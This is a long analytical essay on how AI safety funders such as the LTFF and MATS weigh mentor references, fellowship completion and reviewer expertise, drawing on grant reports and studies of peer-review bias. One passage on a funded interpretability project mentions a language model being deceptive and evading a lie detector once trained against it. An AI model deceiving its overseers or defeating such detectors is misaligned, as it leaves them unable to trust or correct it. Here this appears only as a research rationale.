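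A year later, *The Grant Decision Boundary* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2024) described nine more applications close to the bar. One was for a $40,000 project on how coalitions form in AI governance, to be "mentored by respected AI policy researchers" at a university. The applicant had also made more than 50 episodes of an interview series and led technical research teams. The fund narrowly accepted some of the nine applications and narrowly rejected others, but the list doesn't show which, so readers can't tell whether this applicant got the money.

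On this evidence, a mentor's enthusiasm for a project was not enough to clear a bar of 2.5 if the managers didn't share it and the applicant was otherwise typical. It may have been enough at 2.0, though such an applicant might have cleared the lower bar without the mentor. We can't tell from the lists how often references changed decisions, because each description is only a few lines long and a good reference may have raised some scores without being mentioned.

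### What managers wrote about real grants

The fund's reports on its grants are more useful here, because managers signed their explanations. The clearest case is a grant of $167,480 to Kaarel Hänni and three colleagues, who had begun their project in MATS. They wanted to extend a method by Colin Burns and co-authors for finding what a language model represents as true. The method searches the model's internal activity for a pattern that behaves like truth, for example by requiring that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. The team proposed looking at two statements together, which would add more constraints.

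Thomas Larsen, a guest manager, explained his reasoning in the report by Bergal and colleagues. He asked whether the project would help with alignment if it succeeded, and how likely this team was to succeed. He doubted the method would contribute much to a full solution. It might help developers notice when a model was being deceptive, but he expected it to fail if they then trained the model against the detector. He found the team's ideas reasonable but not amazing. The applicants had published several papers but had no established research record. But they had strong references from Burns and from John Wentworth, one of the first MATS mentors, and Larsen wrote that these made him "a lot more excited about the project".

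Larsen didn't say he would have rejected the application without the references, but they clearly influenced him. Burns was well placed to judge whether the team understood his method, but he also had reason to want other people to develop it. A reference saying the team was good would not have answered Larsen's objection that the detector would fail under training, so the references probably did more to answer his second question than his first.

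Larsen relied less on a reference when he recommended $50,000 for Joseph Bloom, who studied the internal workings of decision transformers, models that choose actions by predicting sequences. Larsen could judge the research himself. He had read Bloom's first results and liked them, and he thought too few people did this kind of interpretability. A reference added that Bloom was very motivated and had been among the top three participants in ARENA, a technical training course for AI safety.

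In the same report, Habryka relied on references for Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical research, which he had engaged with relatively little. He supported Alexander Turner because of the quality of his past work, despite disagreeing with its direction.

In an earlier report, *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), a supervisor's choice more or less settled who received a grant. James Bernardi received $28,320 to spend eight months working with Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford. Evan Hubinger, the manager responsible, had already recommended a grant for someone else to work on the same project, but that person had stopped. Hubinger wrote that he generally wanted to let Cohen decide whom to work with, though he noted that Bernardi had a solid engineering background. Hubinger had judged the project himself earlier, and he left the choice of person to Cohen, who would have to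 work with Bernardi every week.

Zach Freitas-Groff, an economics PhD student, asked for $11,440 to hire research assistants for a study of how long the effects of ballot initiatives last. His references mattered because Bergal was most interested in how the grant could further Freitas-Groff's career. They described him as one of the most promising economists in effective altruism.

For other grants in the report, an adviser strengthened a case that the manager already found convincing. Hubinger was probably more excited about Nick Hay's $150,000 grant than any other he wrote up. Hay planned to build test environments in which an AI system has to learn to fit in with a group of existing agents. Hubinger expected this to be difficult in a way that would teach researchers something about alignment. He also thought Hay's advisers, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, were great. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov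 received $85,530 during his PhD, which David Krueger was supervising. Gleave liked this pairing because he expected students to do better when their interests overlapped strongly with their adviser's.

Managers accepted less evidence when less money was involved. Fabio Haenel asked for $1,571 to attend a summer school on science diplomacy. The head of EA Funds had met him and had a good impression, and because the sum was small, Bergal deferred to Haenel's own opinion of whether the course would be useful.

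An applicant's own record could serve the same purpose as a reference. Dan Hendrycks applied for $10,000 to run a competition for better ways of measuring happiness. Hubinger called his inside-view case for the project "pretty weak", but he thought little could go wrong and was willing to defer to Hendrycks because of his track record. Hendrycks did not take the grant.

A mentor's word was likely to matter most for a first grant, because after that the fund had its own evidence about the grantee. Joe Collman had already received two grants when he applied for another $35,000 to study ways of supervising AI systems. Gleave couldn't fully assess one of Collman's new ideas because it had no detailed write-up yet. He gave Collman the benefit of the doubt after an interview and some valuable earlier findings, but planned to put more weight on concrete output next time. Managers had explained in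 the fund's 2020 session that the bar for renewals tended to be higher, because they were willing to fund projects that would probably fail but not to keep funding ones that had failed.

These cases are a small and favourable sample. The fund paid 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, but its report on that period explains only 15 in detail, and three of those explanations mention references. Another 52 grantees, who received a total of $1.41 million, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. Managers also showed the 2021 write-ups to the grantees before publishing them, which would discourage anyone from printing a lukewarm reference. The reports cover only successful applications, and they don't show how many applicants with excellent references were rejected or how often managers called a reference at all.

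### Opinions that counted against an applicant

*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Zhang, 2023) describes some rejections, which fills in a little of what the reports leave out. Most of the cases came from Zhang's work at the LTFF. He changed details and sometimes merged several cases to protect the people involved.

In one of them, an applicant had "a few endorsements from community members" and used a lot of buzzwords. Zhang and his colleagues read about the work carefully and discussed it, but couldn't see how it differed from research that simply makes AI systems more capable, so they rejected the application. The endorsements didn't outweigh the managers' own reading, although Zhang doesn't describe the endorsers as mentors or say how much they knew about the subject.

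The other opinions in his examples mostly came from people the managers or other funders had found themselves. In one case, an academic wanted money for what the application called a new line of research, in a field no LTFF manager knew. Zhang asked around until he found a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who said the idea was a common line of inquiry there. He later classed this as a problem of character, not competence, presumably because the applicant had misdescribed the work. In another case, he found an acquaintance in the applicant's general field who didn't know the exact specialty but thought the published work lacked rigour by the field's usual standards.

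Opinions like these avoid one weakness of ordinary references, because the applicant hasn't chosen who gives them. But the acquaintance was not a specialist in the applicant's subject, and someone doing unusual work might reasonably object to being judged by a person from a neighbouring field.

Asking around could also uncover misconduct. After another manager passed on rumours about one applicant, Zhang investigated and found enough problems of integrity or character that he wasn't willing to recommend a grant. His examples of such problems were credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data, harm to colleagues, and broken contracts. In a separate case, another funder told him about serious doubts over a project leader's competence in a sensitive field. A grantmaker can't find such problems by reading a research proposal, however well she understands the research, so even a manager who trusted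 her own judgement of every project would have had reason to call people who had worked with the applicant.

But Zhang also gave an example of how too much caution in such checks can cause harm. He had minor worries about one applicant's history and began to look into them, then learned that another funder had already made the grant without, as far as he could tell, doing the same checks. He followed up later and was reasonably sure that none of his worries had come true.

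Zhang focused on adverse selection, where the projects still looking for money are worse on average than they appear because earlier funders have already funded some of the good ones and rejected some of the bad ones. A donor who reads only the application can't see this. Some donors told a manager that they had funded a project because they were confident the LTFF would also have funded it, but more slowly. In several cases, the LTFF had already rejected the project. These donors had treated their guess about the fund's opinion as an endorsement.

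The obvious remedy is for funders to talk to each other, but whether that helps depends on how harmful the worst projects are compared with how good the best ones are. One commenter on Zhang's post warned that a bad project in this field can do more damage than wasting its grant, for instance if someone handles dangerous information recklessly. A grantmaker at Manifund responded with two imaginary sets of 100 projects, in which 95 achieve roughly nothing:

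- In the first set, one project is worth +1,000 and four are worth −100 each. Funding everything yields +600, ignoring the cost of the grants. A check that stops all four harmful projects saves 400, but it does more harm than good if it has more than a 40% chance of also stopping the best project.
- In the second set, two projects are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each. Funding everything yields −1,000, so even a check that stops all five of these projects is an improvement.

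The Manifund grantmaker thought reality was closer to the first set, and that the best projects often don't look especially good at the start. Zhang saw a risk in many funders deciding separately, because the most optimistic of them can fund a harmful project that all the others turned down. Zhang also saw a risk in close coordination, because funders may all make the same mistake about an unusual but excellent project.

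According to one reply to Zhang, the LTFF and a team at Open Philanthropy had privately shared some information fairly regularly for about a year, though data protection made this difficult for most applications. A critic objected that each funder should make its own judgement, and that funders shouldn't pass along one acquaintance's opinion as though it were a finding. This seems right for opinions about research quality, which should count only once no matter how many funders repeat them.

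The fund didn't publish its reasons for rejecting individual applicants. Zhang argued that doing so could reveal private information, embarrass people who had less power than the fund, and lead other funders to copy a highly subjective decision. It might also have discouraged promising people from applying. Applicants usually didn't get detailed reasons privately either. Zhang once wrote fairly elaborate feedback for someone but was talked out of sending it, and later thought that was probably the right decision. A researcher might therefore name the same person to the next funder without knowing that their reference had been damaging.

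## What completing a mentored fellowship shows

Applicants can list a completed mentored fellowship on a CV, where a grantmaker can see it without calling anyone. MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is a large fellowship for such a small field, and by 2026 it counted 527 alumni and more than 100 mentors. Its fellows spend eight to ten weeks on a project with a mentor, and many then continue in an extension.

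### Where the mentor's judgement enters

MATS chooses its mentors first and then lets each mentor choose fellows. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues explain in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that MATS considers mentors the best judges of who can contribute to their own research projects. Mentors can therefore reject a good researcher, for instance because her interests lie elsewhere.

*MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil et al., 2023) reports that MATS accepted 69 of 461 applicants, about 15%, for an online training phase. Mentors generally set demanding questions and tasks, and their acceptance rates ranged from zero to 31%. One mentor accepted nobody because no application was good enough. A grantmaker who sees MATS on a CV therefore needs to know which mentor the applicant had. Even then, a low acceptance rate may only mean that the mentor is popular.

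Some mentors judged applicants on more than their applications. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, took 30 people into a month of training before the winter 2023–24 programme and kept ten, mainly based on a research sprint they did in pairs. MATS also paid for coding tests that winter, and 40% of the people it accepted had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. But it could afford tests for at most a third of each mentor's applicants, and the mentors chose who took them.

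Money affected admission too. MATS cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour that winter, which made room for about 18 more fellows in a cohort of 63. At the old rate, MATS would have rejected those 18 people, even though their abilities would have been the same.

Once the project starts, the mentor can see how the fellow works, though often not for long. The median winter fellow's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them. In the summer cohort, about a quarter of fellows had complete control over their research direction, another quarter worked on a project their mentor had assigned or listed, and the rest were in between. About half said their mentor discussed only the broad outlines of the research. One remote fellow in the winter cohort met their mentor for 20 to 30 minutes a week towards the end and did most of the project without the mentor's help. That fellow may have shown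 more independence than the others, but the mentor saw less of their work.

Fellows also had a reason to hide their difficulties, because mentors helped decide who could stay on and might later speak to grantmakers. MATS therefore employed coaches who didn't tell mentors what fellows had said. By the winter it had mostly replaced the coaches with research managers, who also worked with the mentors. A mentor with a good research manager may now know more about a fellow's problems than they would learn from two hours a week with the fellow.

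When MATS reviewed fellows for an extension, it asked for the mentor's endorsement, but it also had some evidence from other people. Halfway through the project, each fellow wrote a plan that described a risk from AI, how the research would reduce it, and what the fellow would do next. In the summer, a staff member and seven alumni graded these plans, giving an average of 74 out of 100. Fellows lost the most marks on the risk and on how their research would reduce it, which are the parts a grantmaker would most want them to get right. The grades are hard to interpret, though, because some fellows who already had funding neglected the plan, and some mentors told fellows to focus on their research instead.

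### Selection, learning and approval

When someone has completed MATS, a grantmaker can most safely conclude that a mentor once selected her from a strong pool. She may also have learned a good deal, and her mentor may still think well of her, but the grantmaker needs separate evidence for each of these.

The evidence on learning comes mostly from the fellows themselves, and nobody tested their research skills before and after the fellowship. In the summer of 2023, fellows rated the improvement in their technical skills at 7.2 out of 10, where 1 meant no improvement over what they would otherwise have done that summer. On another ten-point scale, their knowledge of the main alignment organisations' agendas rose by 1.75 points.

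The MATS fellows became more confident about asking for money. At the start, 70% lacked confidence in writing a grant proposal, and by the end 80% were confident. Thomas Larsen of the LTFF had run a workshop for them on how the fund made decisions, and many reused parts of their research plans in their applications. This training is useful, but it makes a well-written proposal from a MATS fellow weaker evidence of research ability than an equally good one from someone without such help.

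Mentors were enthusiastic about nearly every fellow. When MATS asked how strongly they supported each fellow continuing their research, the average answer was 8.1 out of 10 in both cohorts, and 94% of the summer fellows got at least a 7. Yet the summer retrospective says that some fellows were unlikely ever to do alignment research valuable enough to justify mentoring them. The mentors' ratings can't have helped much to identify these fellows. Rocket and colleagues caution that mentors had different standards and that not all of them answered.

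Narrower questions separated the fellows better. In the winter, mentors thought that 77% of the 56 fellows they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and 16% could found a new research organisation. A grantmaker calling a mentor would probably learn more by asking questions like these than by asking whether the fellow deserves support.

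### Who paid for extensions

For the extension that began in September 2023, MATS considered the mentor's endorsement, the grade for the research plan, and whether the fellow had found outside money, typically from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. It accepted 25 of the 33 fellows who applied. Its call for applications for the following winter said that extension decisions depended largely on mentors' endorsements and outside funding. The arrangement was still in place for winter 2024–25, when MATS's *Program Overview* said that fellows with money from the LTFF or another funder would continue, subject to a review by their mentor.

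MATS wanted the outside funding partly because it came with a second opinion on the research. But that opinion could depend on the mentor's. For example, one of the references that helped Kaarel Hänni's team with the LTFF came from a MATS mentor. If a mentor's praise helps a fellow win a grant, and MATS then counts both the grant and the mentor's endorsement in the fellow's favour, it counts some of the same praise twice.

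The funder's second opinion also depended on how much money it had. According to a report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, the LTFF accepted 19.3% of applications between May 2023 and March 2024, roughly half its rate over the previous 16 months. A fellow who missed a grant because the funder was short of money could miss the extension too.

MATS fellows contributed to the shortage. A questioner in Zhang's 2023 question session quoted the LTFF's explanation that many MATS participants had applied at once to continue their research, and that their applications were both urgent and better than usual. Bergal and colleagues report that monthly applications to the fund had already risen from 35 in late 2021 to 90 in early 2023. If most of the 33 fellows who wanted a summer extension applied to the LTFF, they would have added about a third of a normal month's applications.

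The timing was also bad. Fellows wrote their research plans around early August, about six weeks before the extension began on 18 September, but the fund was taking about two months on average to answer. In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) temporarily put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had met its bar for funding. Someone who had applied in late April commented that they had received no answer after about four months and two emails.

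Open Philanthropy had no open programme for technical safety research to which fellows could apply instead, though one of its grantmakers, speaking personally in the question session, thought it might fund some MATS fellows. Donors eased the shortage just before the extension began. On 13 September, Zhang, writing as Linch (2023), reported that the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with Open Philanthropy's matching.

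By 2026 MATS was funding extensions itself. It reports that over 80% of fellows receive one, with a stipend of $7,680 a month and another $8,000 a month for computing. The stipend comes to about $92,000 over a full year, more than twice the LTFF's average grant in the year to March 2023.

| Cohort | Fellows in the main phase | Share of all fellows extended | Length of extension | Usual source of money |
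|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 42% | About 4 months | LTFF or Open Philanthropy |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 57% | About 4 months | LTFF or Open Philanthropy |
| Reported in 2026 | Not given | Over 80% | 6 to 12 months | MATS |

The first two shares are lower than MATS's published acceptance rates of 76% and 72% because many fellows didn't apply for an extension.

The change moves the decision about a fellow's first long period of funding from an outside grantmaker to the programme. Donors still have to decide whether to fund MATS, but they no longer need to assess each fellow and may look mainly at the mentors. Rocket and colleagues wrote that the number of fellows MATS could afford in the winter depended partly on funders' enthusiasm for that cohort's mentors.

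I think the main loss is that nobody outside the programme has to find the fellow's next project worth paying for.

An LTFF manager could turn down a fellow even if her mentor liked her. MATS wants its alumni to publish, and a mentor gains from having a fellow for longer, so both have some reason to be generous. But fellows no longer have to spend the end of a short project applying for money, and they have more work to show by the time they approach an outside funder. When MATS surveyed the fellows in its spring 2024 extension, most said they had been far from publishable results after the first ten weeks. By the end of the extension, about 75% had released something, such as a paper, a blog post or code.

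An extension that most fellows receive is only weak evidence in a fellow's favour, but lacking one can count more heavily against them. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of 100 fellows would go on to do good work, and that MATS extends 95% of those and 65% of the others, or 80 people in all. The estimated chance that a fellow will do good work then rises from 50% to 59% if they are extended and falls to about 13% if they are refused. This applies only to fellows who wanted an extension. Others will have left for a job or gone back to a PhD, so a grantmaker should ask why a fellow has no extension before drawing any conclusion.

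### Counting one mentor three times

Suppose a former MATS fellow applies to a fund. Her mentor admitted her to the programme, she completed her project with him, and he now gives her a good reference. Because all three involve the same mentor, they are probably not three independent points in her favour.

Take the invented figures from the earlier example, a starting chance of 20% (odds of 0.25) and a likelihood ratio of 3.5 for an endorsement. If the fund manager multiplies by 3.5 for each of the three points, the estimate rises quickly:

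- Admission takes the odds to 0.875, a chance of 47%.
- Completion takes them to about 3.06, a chance of 75%.
- The reference takes them to about 10.7, a chance of 91%.

If the mentor formed his opinion when he read her application and never changed it, the manager has one endorsement and should have stopped at 47%.

Usually he will have learned something in between, so the later points can deserve some weight. To decide how much, the manager has to compare good and weak applicants who passed the earlier stages. If nearly everyone admitted finishes, completion has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and hardly changes the estimate. For example, nobody dropped out of the spring 2024 extension, so finishing it did not distinguish any fellow from the others.

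A mentor's reference is stronger evidence if he is willing to change his mind about fellows who turn out to be weak. Suppose he recommends 80% of his good fellows and 60% of his weak ones. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.33, and his reference raises the chance that a fellow is good from 47% to 54%. If he recommends only 30% of his weak fellows, the ratio is about 2.67 and the chance rises to 70%. Since mentors gave 94% of the summer 2023 fellows at least 7 out of 10 for continued support, 54% seems more realistic for a reference that contains only general praise.

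A manager can also double-count an applicant's admission to MATS if she starts from the success rate of earlier MATS fellows. That rate already accounts for admission, so she should adjust it only for what distinguishes the applicant from other fellows.

Evidence from people who didn't rely on the mentor is more useful. A coding test, a grade from alumni who read the research plan, an opinion from another mentor who worked with the fellow, or a paper that the manager reads herself could each reveal something the mentor missed.

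### What the alumni figures leave open

MATS reports that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work in AI safety or security. An earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), found that 78% of respondents from the first four cohorts were working on alignment. Only 72 people, or 46% of those alumni, responded. That implies there were about 157 alumni, of whom 56 said they worked on alignment. The true share would be 36% if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment, and 90% if all of them did. Alumni who had left the field were probably less likely to respond, though some busy researchers will have ignored the survey too.

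MATS's follow-up on its spring 2024 extension is less flattering. About five months after the extension ended, MATS heard from 18 of the 36 fellows. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three had no job. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to do so and then did. MATS published these results itself and called the unemployment a partial failure to prepare fellows for what followed the extension.

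None of these figures has a comparison group, so we can't use them to separate the effect of training from that of selection. MATS picks capable people who already want to work on AI safety. Half of the summer 2023 fellows said that without the programme they might have done independent research, and 46% said they might have studied by themselves (they could choose more than one answer). Some would presumably have ended up in the field anyway.

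The people whom MATS narrowly rejects would make a good comparison, because MATS says they are generally quite talented. If 60% of them also went on to work in AI safety, the programme could account for at most about 20 percentage points of its 80%. If only 20% did, its effect would look much larger. Even this comparison would measure whether people got work in the field, which is easier to count than whether the work was good.

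A grantmaker who only wants to know whether a MATS graduate will do well may not care whether MATS selects capable researchers or trains them. This distinction matters more for an applicant who never attended. If MATS mainly selects, a rejection is some evidence against her, but never having applied is not. If MATS mainly trains, the grantmaker should check whether she has learned the same things elsewhere.

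### How an early award brings later ones

Like the careers of endorsed applicants, alumni careers can also be misleading, because funders may support people partly for having been fellows. Six of the 18 people in the spring 2024 follow-up were doing independent research, which often depends on grants.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, measured a similar effect among Dutch scientists. The title refers to a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. The main Dutch research council offers recent PhDs a grant of up to €250,000, scores their proposals, and funds everyone above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are nearly the same, so later differences between them are probably due to the grant. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

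Of the applicants who narrowly won, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those who narrowly lost. After eight years, the narrow winners had received more than twice as much later funding as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000 excluding the first grant. They were also more likely to have become full professors (28% against 19%). Applicants one step apart elsewhere in the ranking showed no such gap, so it's hard to attribute the difference to ability.

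Part of the explanation is that only 40% of the narrow losers applied for a mid-career grant, against 59% of the narrow winners. But the winners who applied also did better. Dividing each group's success rate by its application rate shows that about 44% of the narrow winners who applied succeeded, against 25% of the narrow losers. Because people chose whether to apply, the applicants may not be as well matched as the two full groups were at the start.

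Bol and colleagues found no evidence that the winners earned this advantage through better research. Publications, citations and the h-index, which combines the two, showed no jump at the cut-off after the award. Later panels may have been impressed by the first award, or the grant may have given winners more time to write a good second proposal. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a study of applicants in the United Kingdom, also found that an early grant led to more research income later but no other academic differences overall, although women who won gained more citations and influence than women who didn't.

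Nobody has run this test on alignment researchers. A MATS place also differs from a Dutch grant because it comes with supervision and colleagues as well as money. But alignment funders can see an applicant's earlier awards and often treat them as a sign of quality, and Bol and colleagues think these conditions allow the effect to spread. A researcher who narrowly missed MATS may also give up on later applications. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, so that the good ones try again.

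### Learning to choose a question

A fellow could complete all of this by carrying out a mentor's ideas well. MATS can reasonably reply that it also tries to teach fellows to have their own ideas. It selects and trains them for "taste", its term for the judgement to choose a research direction, question its assumptions and abandon it when it stops being promising. Fellows are supposed to become more independent of their mentors during the programme, and the extension gives them more freedom. When MATS chooses mentors, it also considers whether an agenda might lead to a new way of thinking about the problem.

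Fellows in the summer of 2023 rated the improvement in their ability to revise a research direction independently at about 7 out of 10. Mentors rated the fellows' current ability at 7.1, where a 7 meant that a fellow could typically find and pursue fruitful directions without help. These ratings are encouraging, but a fellow can become good at revising a direction without having started one. One fellow praised the mentor's sense of which research was worth doing and thought they would otherwise have worked on "far less promising stuff". That fellow benefited, but it isn't clear whether they learned to make such choices or had a mentor who made them well.

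The LTFF's managers didn't assume that MATS graduates excelled at working independently. When Gabriel Mukobi asked for help with the cost of a master's degree at Stanford, they compared him with MATS graduates whose applications were close to the funding bar. According to Zhang and colleagues, the managers thought he was better than the median MATS graduate at coming up with strategic directions independently and at motivating himself. They noted that he might get less alignment mentorship than a fellow on an extension would, but they gave him $40,680.

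## Whether endorsement favours known agendas over unfamiliar ones

The LTFF's managers liked Mukobi's ability to find his own directions, but he was asking for help with a degree. An originator asks for something harder to approve, such as a year's pay to pursue a question that no established researcher is working on. The argument that endorsement works against her has three premises:

1. Most people whose endorsement counts with funders have research agendas of their own.
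2. They understand work near those agendas better than other work, and they vouch for it more readily.
3. Funders who lack time or technical knowledge rely on what these people tell them.

If all three hold, then of two applicants whose research would be equally valuable, the one extending a known agenda is more likely to get funding. This can happen without anyone acting badly. A mentor may have nothing to say about an idea he doesn't understand, and a grantmaker who hears nothing about one applicant may sensibly prefer another she has heard good things about.

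### Who is in a position to endorse

Most endorsers probably have a research agenda of their own. Researchers usually become known to funders by publishing a connected series of results, and MATS lets its mentors pick fellows for the mentors' own projects. When Kaarel Hänni's team applied to the LTFF, one of their references came from Collin Burns, whose method they wanted to extend.

Nobody seems to have counted how often endorsements go to known agendas rather than unfamiliar ones. The nearest thing to testimony is *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* by plex, who maintained a list of AI safety funders for several years. When plex suggested people to whom Manifund might give a budget, one criterion was that they weren't "purely focused on their own agenda". Presumably plex thought some otherwise good candidates were focused only on their own agendas.

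A former employer or someone who runs a training course can vouch for an applicant whatever question she studies. Joseph Bloom's reference described his motivation and his place near the top of the ARENA course, and it would have been just as informative if he had proposed an unfamiliar project. Someone with a new agenda may therefore have several people who will vouch for her but nobody who will vouch for her project.

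Some mentors also supervise work they didn't think of. Some MATS fellows choose their own research direction, but only after a mentor has picked them from a large pool.

Even a scrupulous mentor is likely to rate his own agenda too highly. *The Quality of Expertise*, a theoretical paper, derives this from the fact that researchers choose what to study. If ten directions are equally promising and a researcher estimates the value of each with some error, he will work on the one with the highest estimate, which he has probably overestimated. This can happen even if his errors cancel out across all ten.

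Researchers who propose their own ideas choose their questions the same way mentors do, so they are probably too optimistic as well. But five mentors who share an agenda can all recommend it to a funder, while a researcher with a new idea may be the only one optimistic about it, and grantmakers already expect applicants to praise their own proposals.

### NIH reviewers and work like their own

The best evidence on how experts treat work close to their own comes from medical research, and the two main studies disagree.

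In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) examined grant review at the US National Institutes of Health, where committees of working scientists score applications. She found that reviewers were both better informed about projects in their own area and more biased towards them.

Li's 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, covers almost 100,000 applications and describes the method in detail, though its figures may differ slightly from the published ones. Li treated a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so simply comparing applicants with and without related reviewers would have confused favouritism with quality.

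Li got around this by comparing applicants at the same meeting who had the same total number of related reviewers but different numbers of related permanent members. Permanent members served for four years and had more influence than temporary members, who had similar qualifications. Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, the same benefit as improving the application by a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much applications vary in quality).

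Li quotes a guide for applicants in which an NIH reviewer who specialised in neurotoxicology says, "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science."

But these reviewers also had relevant expertise. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) explains that committees with a closely related reviewer were better at choosing applications that later earned many citations. Li estimated that excluding such reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%. She says the benefits of their expertise only weakly outweigh the harm from their bias, so a funder that banned them would probably do slightly worse.

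An applicant whose work nobody on the committee has cited gets neither the favouritism nor the expert reading. She may benefit if her project is weak and nobody present can see its flaws, but nobody can recognise an excellent project either. The lack of an informed reader therefore does the most harm to applicants with the best original work.

### How knowledge and bias combine

In a simple model in Li's draft, a reviewer advises a committee that wants to fund any project worth more than a threshold, U. He knows more about projects in his own area, but he gains a personal benefit, B, when the committee funds one of them. He recommends a project outside his area if he expects it to be worth more than U, and one in his area if he expects it to be worth more than U − B.

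Invented numbers can illustrate the effect on an originator. Suppose the bar is 2.5, and familiar and unfamiliar projects alike are worth 2 on average. The adviser's estimates for familiar projects are evenly spread from 0 to 4. He knows too little about unfamiliar projects to rate them far from the average, so his estimates for those are spread only from 1 to 3.

- He recommends 25% of unfamiliar projects, because a quarter of his estimates for them exceed 2.5.
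- If he is completely unbiased, he recommends about 38% of familiar projects. The gap between 25% and 38% comes entirely from how much he knows.
- If funding a familiar project gives him a benefit worth 1 point, he recommends every familiar project that he expects to be worth more than 1.5, or about 63% of them.

The committee should still follow the biased adviser's recommendations, because the familiar projects he recommends are worth 2.75 on average, which is above the bar. If his personal benefit were 2 points instead of 1, he would recommend every familiar project worth more than 0.5, the average would fall to 2.25, and the committee would do better to ignore him. In this example, his recommendations stop being useful once his benefit exceeds 1.5 points.

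So even a fair mentor would recommend fewer unfamiliar projects if the bar for recommendation is above the quality of the average project. To fix this, a funder would have to find somebody who understands the unfamiliar project or give its originator a way to make it easier to understand, because choosing more honest mentors wouldn't help.

### An experiment with the opposite result

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. They received 150 short proposals for research on endocrine (hormonal) diseases and recruited 142 accomplished researchers to evaluate them, some of whom had never worked on these diseases. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly chosen proposals from 1 to 10. Evaluators didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it,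 and applicants didn't know who judged them.

Boudreau and colleagues measured how close each evaluator's work was to each proposal by comparing the keywords on the evaluator's papers with the standard medical keywords a librarian had assigned to the proposal. Evaluators gave lower scores to work close to their own. Those who had never published on endocrine disease gave scores 0.37 points higher on average than those who had. On the finer keyword measure, scores rose by about 0.9 points from the closest possible evaluator to the most distant, after adjusting for differences in evaluators' generosity and proposals' quality.

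This contradicts the claim that experts go easy on their own field, at least in this setting. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more faults. If evaluators had been protecting their interests, they should have reacted especially strongly to the proposals closest to their own work, or to close proposals that were highly novel and might threaten that work. Neither happened, and senior and junior evaluators behaved alike.

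Both studies can be right. NIH reviewers knew whose application they were reading and discussed it in a meeting, while the medical school's evaluators scored anonymous text on their own. Boudreau and colleagues note these differences. A mentor giving a reference is much more like the NIH reviewer, since he knows the applicant and may gain a year of work on his own agenda.

The experiment is a better guide to what happens when a fund manager sends a stranger's proposal to a specialist. A manager who sends familiar projects to specialists and unfamiliar ones to generalists might even give the unfamiliar ones a small advantage, because generalists will miss some of the faults.

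When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the proposals using only the scores of the closest experts, the average proposal moved by about 32 places out of 150. A fund that asks one adviser about an application could easily get a different answer from another adviser.

### Novel proposals without any endorsers

Boudreau and colleagues also measured each proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of biomedical papers. A proposal with 12 keywords, about the average number, has 66 possible pairs. Scores fell by 2.67 points from the least to the most novel proposals, about one standard deviation of all the scores.

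Nearly all of this drop in scores came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the rest, slightly more novel proposals scored higher. This pattern would favour a researcher who adds one new idea to a familiar agenda.

An originator's proposal will often be both highly novel and distant from its evaluator's expertise. Having the most distant evaluator adds 0.9 points and the greatest novelty subtracts 2.7, so her proposal would score about 1.8 points below a familiar one read by a close expert. This sum is crude, because both figures describe extremes and most of the penalty for novelty came at the top of the scale.

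The novelty result is also less secure than the distance result, because Boudreau and colleagues could randomise which evaluators scored a proposal but not how novel it was. They had to rely on 689 scores for proposals from inside the university, where they could adjust for the author's publications and citations, the topic, and features such as the proposal's length. They couldn't rule out that highly novel proposals really are worse on average.

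They did find one reason to doubt this explanation. Evaluators in the experiment mostly gave novel proposals lower scores, but didn't disagree about them any more than about ordinary ones. If novel projects are long shots, some evaluators might be expected to see a breakthrough where others see a waste of money. At the LTFF, one manager sometimes backed a project that a colleague considered useless, and that support could help an unusual project get funded. The experiment suggests that originators of novel projects are less likely to find such a supporter than they might hope.

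The most novel proposals in this competition did badly, even though no one vouched for the applicants and the evaluators didn't know their names. If alignment grantmakers behave the same way, a fund that stopped consulting mentors would remove only part of the disadvantage faced by researchers with new agendas, because its own managers might also undervalue ideas that don't fit what they already know.

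Selection for academic positions seems more like selection at the NIH. Bocconi University's *Merit Is Not Enough* describes a study that used AI to compare more than 40,000 abstracts. Candidates whose research closely matched a committee member's were more likely to be selected, regardless of the quality of their publications. The item calls this "self-similarity bias". Like Li's study, this one suggests that people favour work like their own when they choose among named candidates, though it concerns careers rather than individual projects.

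### What happens to a field when its leader dies

An established researcher can also influence which projects people propose. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by looking at eminent life scientists who died prematurely. The timing of an early death usually has little to do with the state of the scientist's field, so a change in the field afterwards probably results from the scientist's absence.

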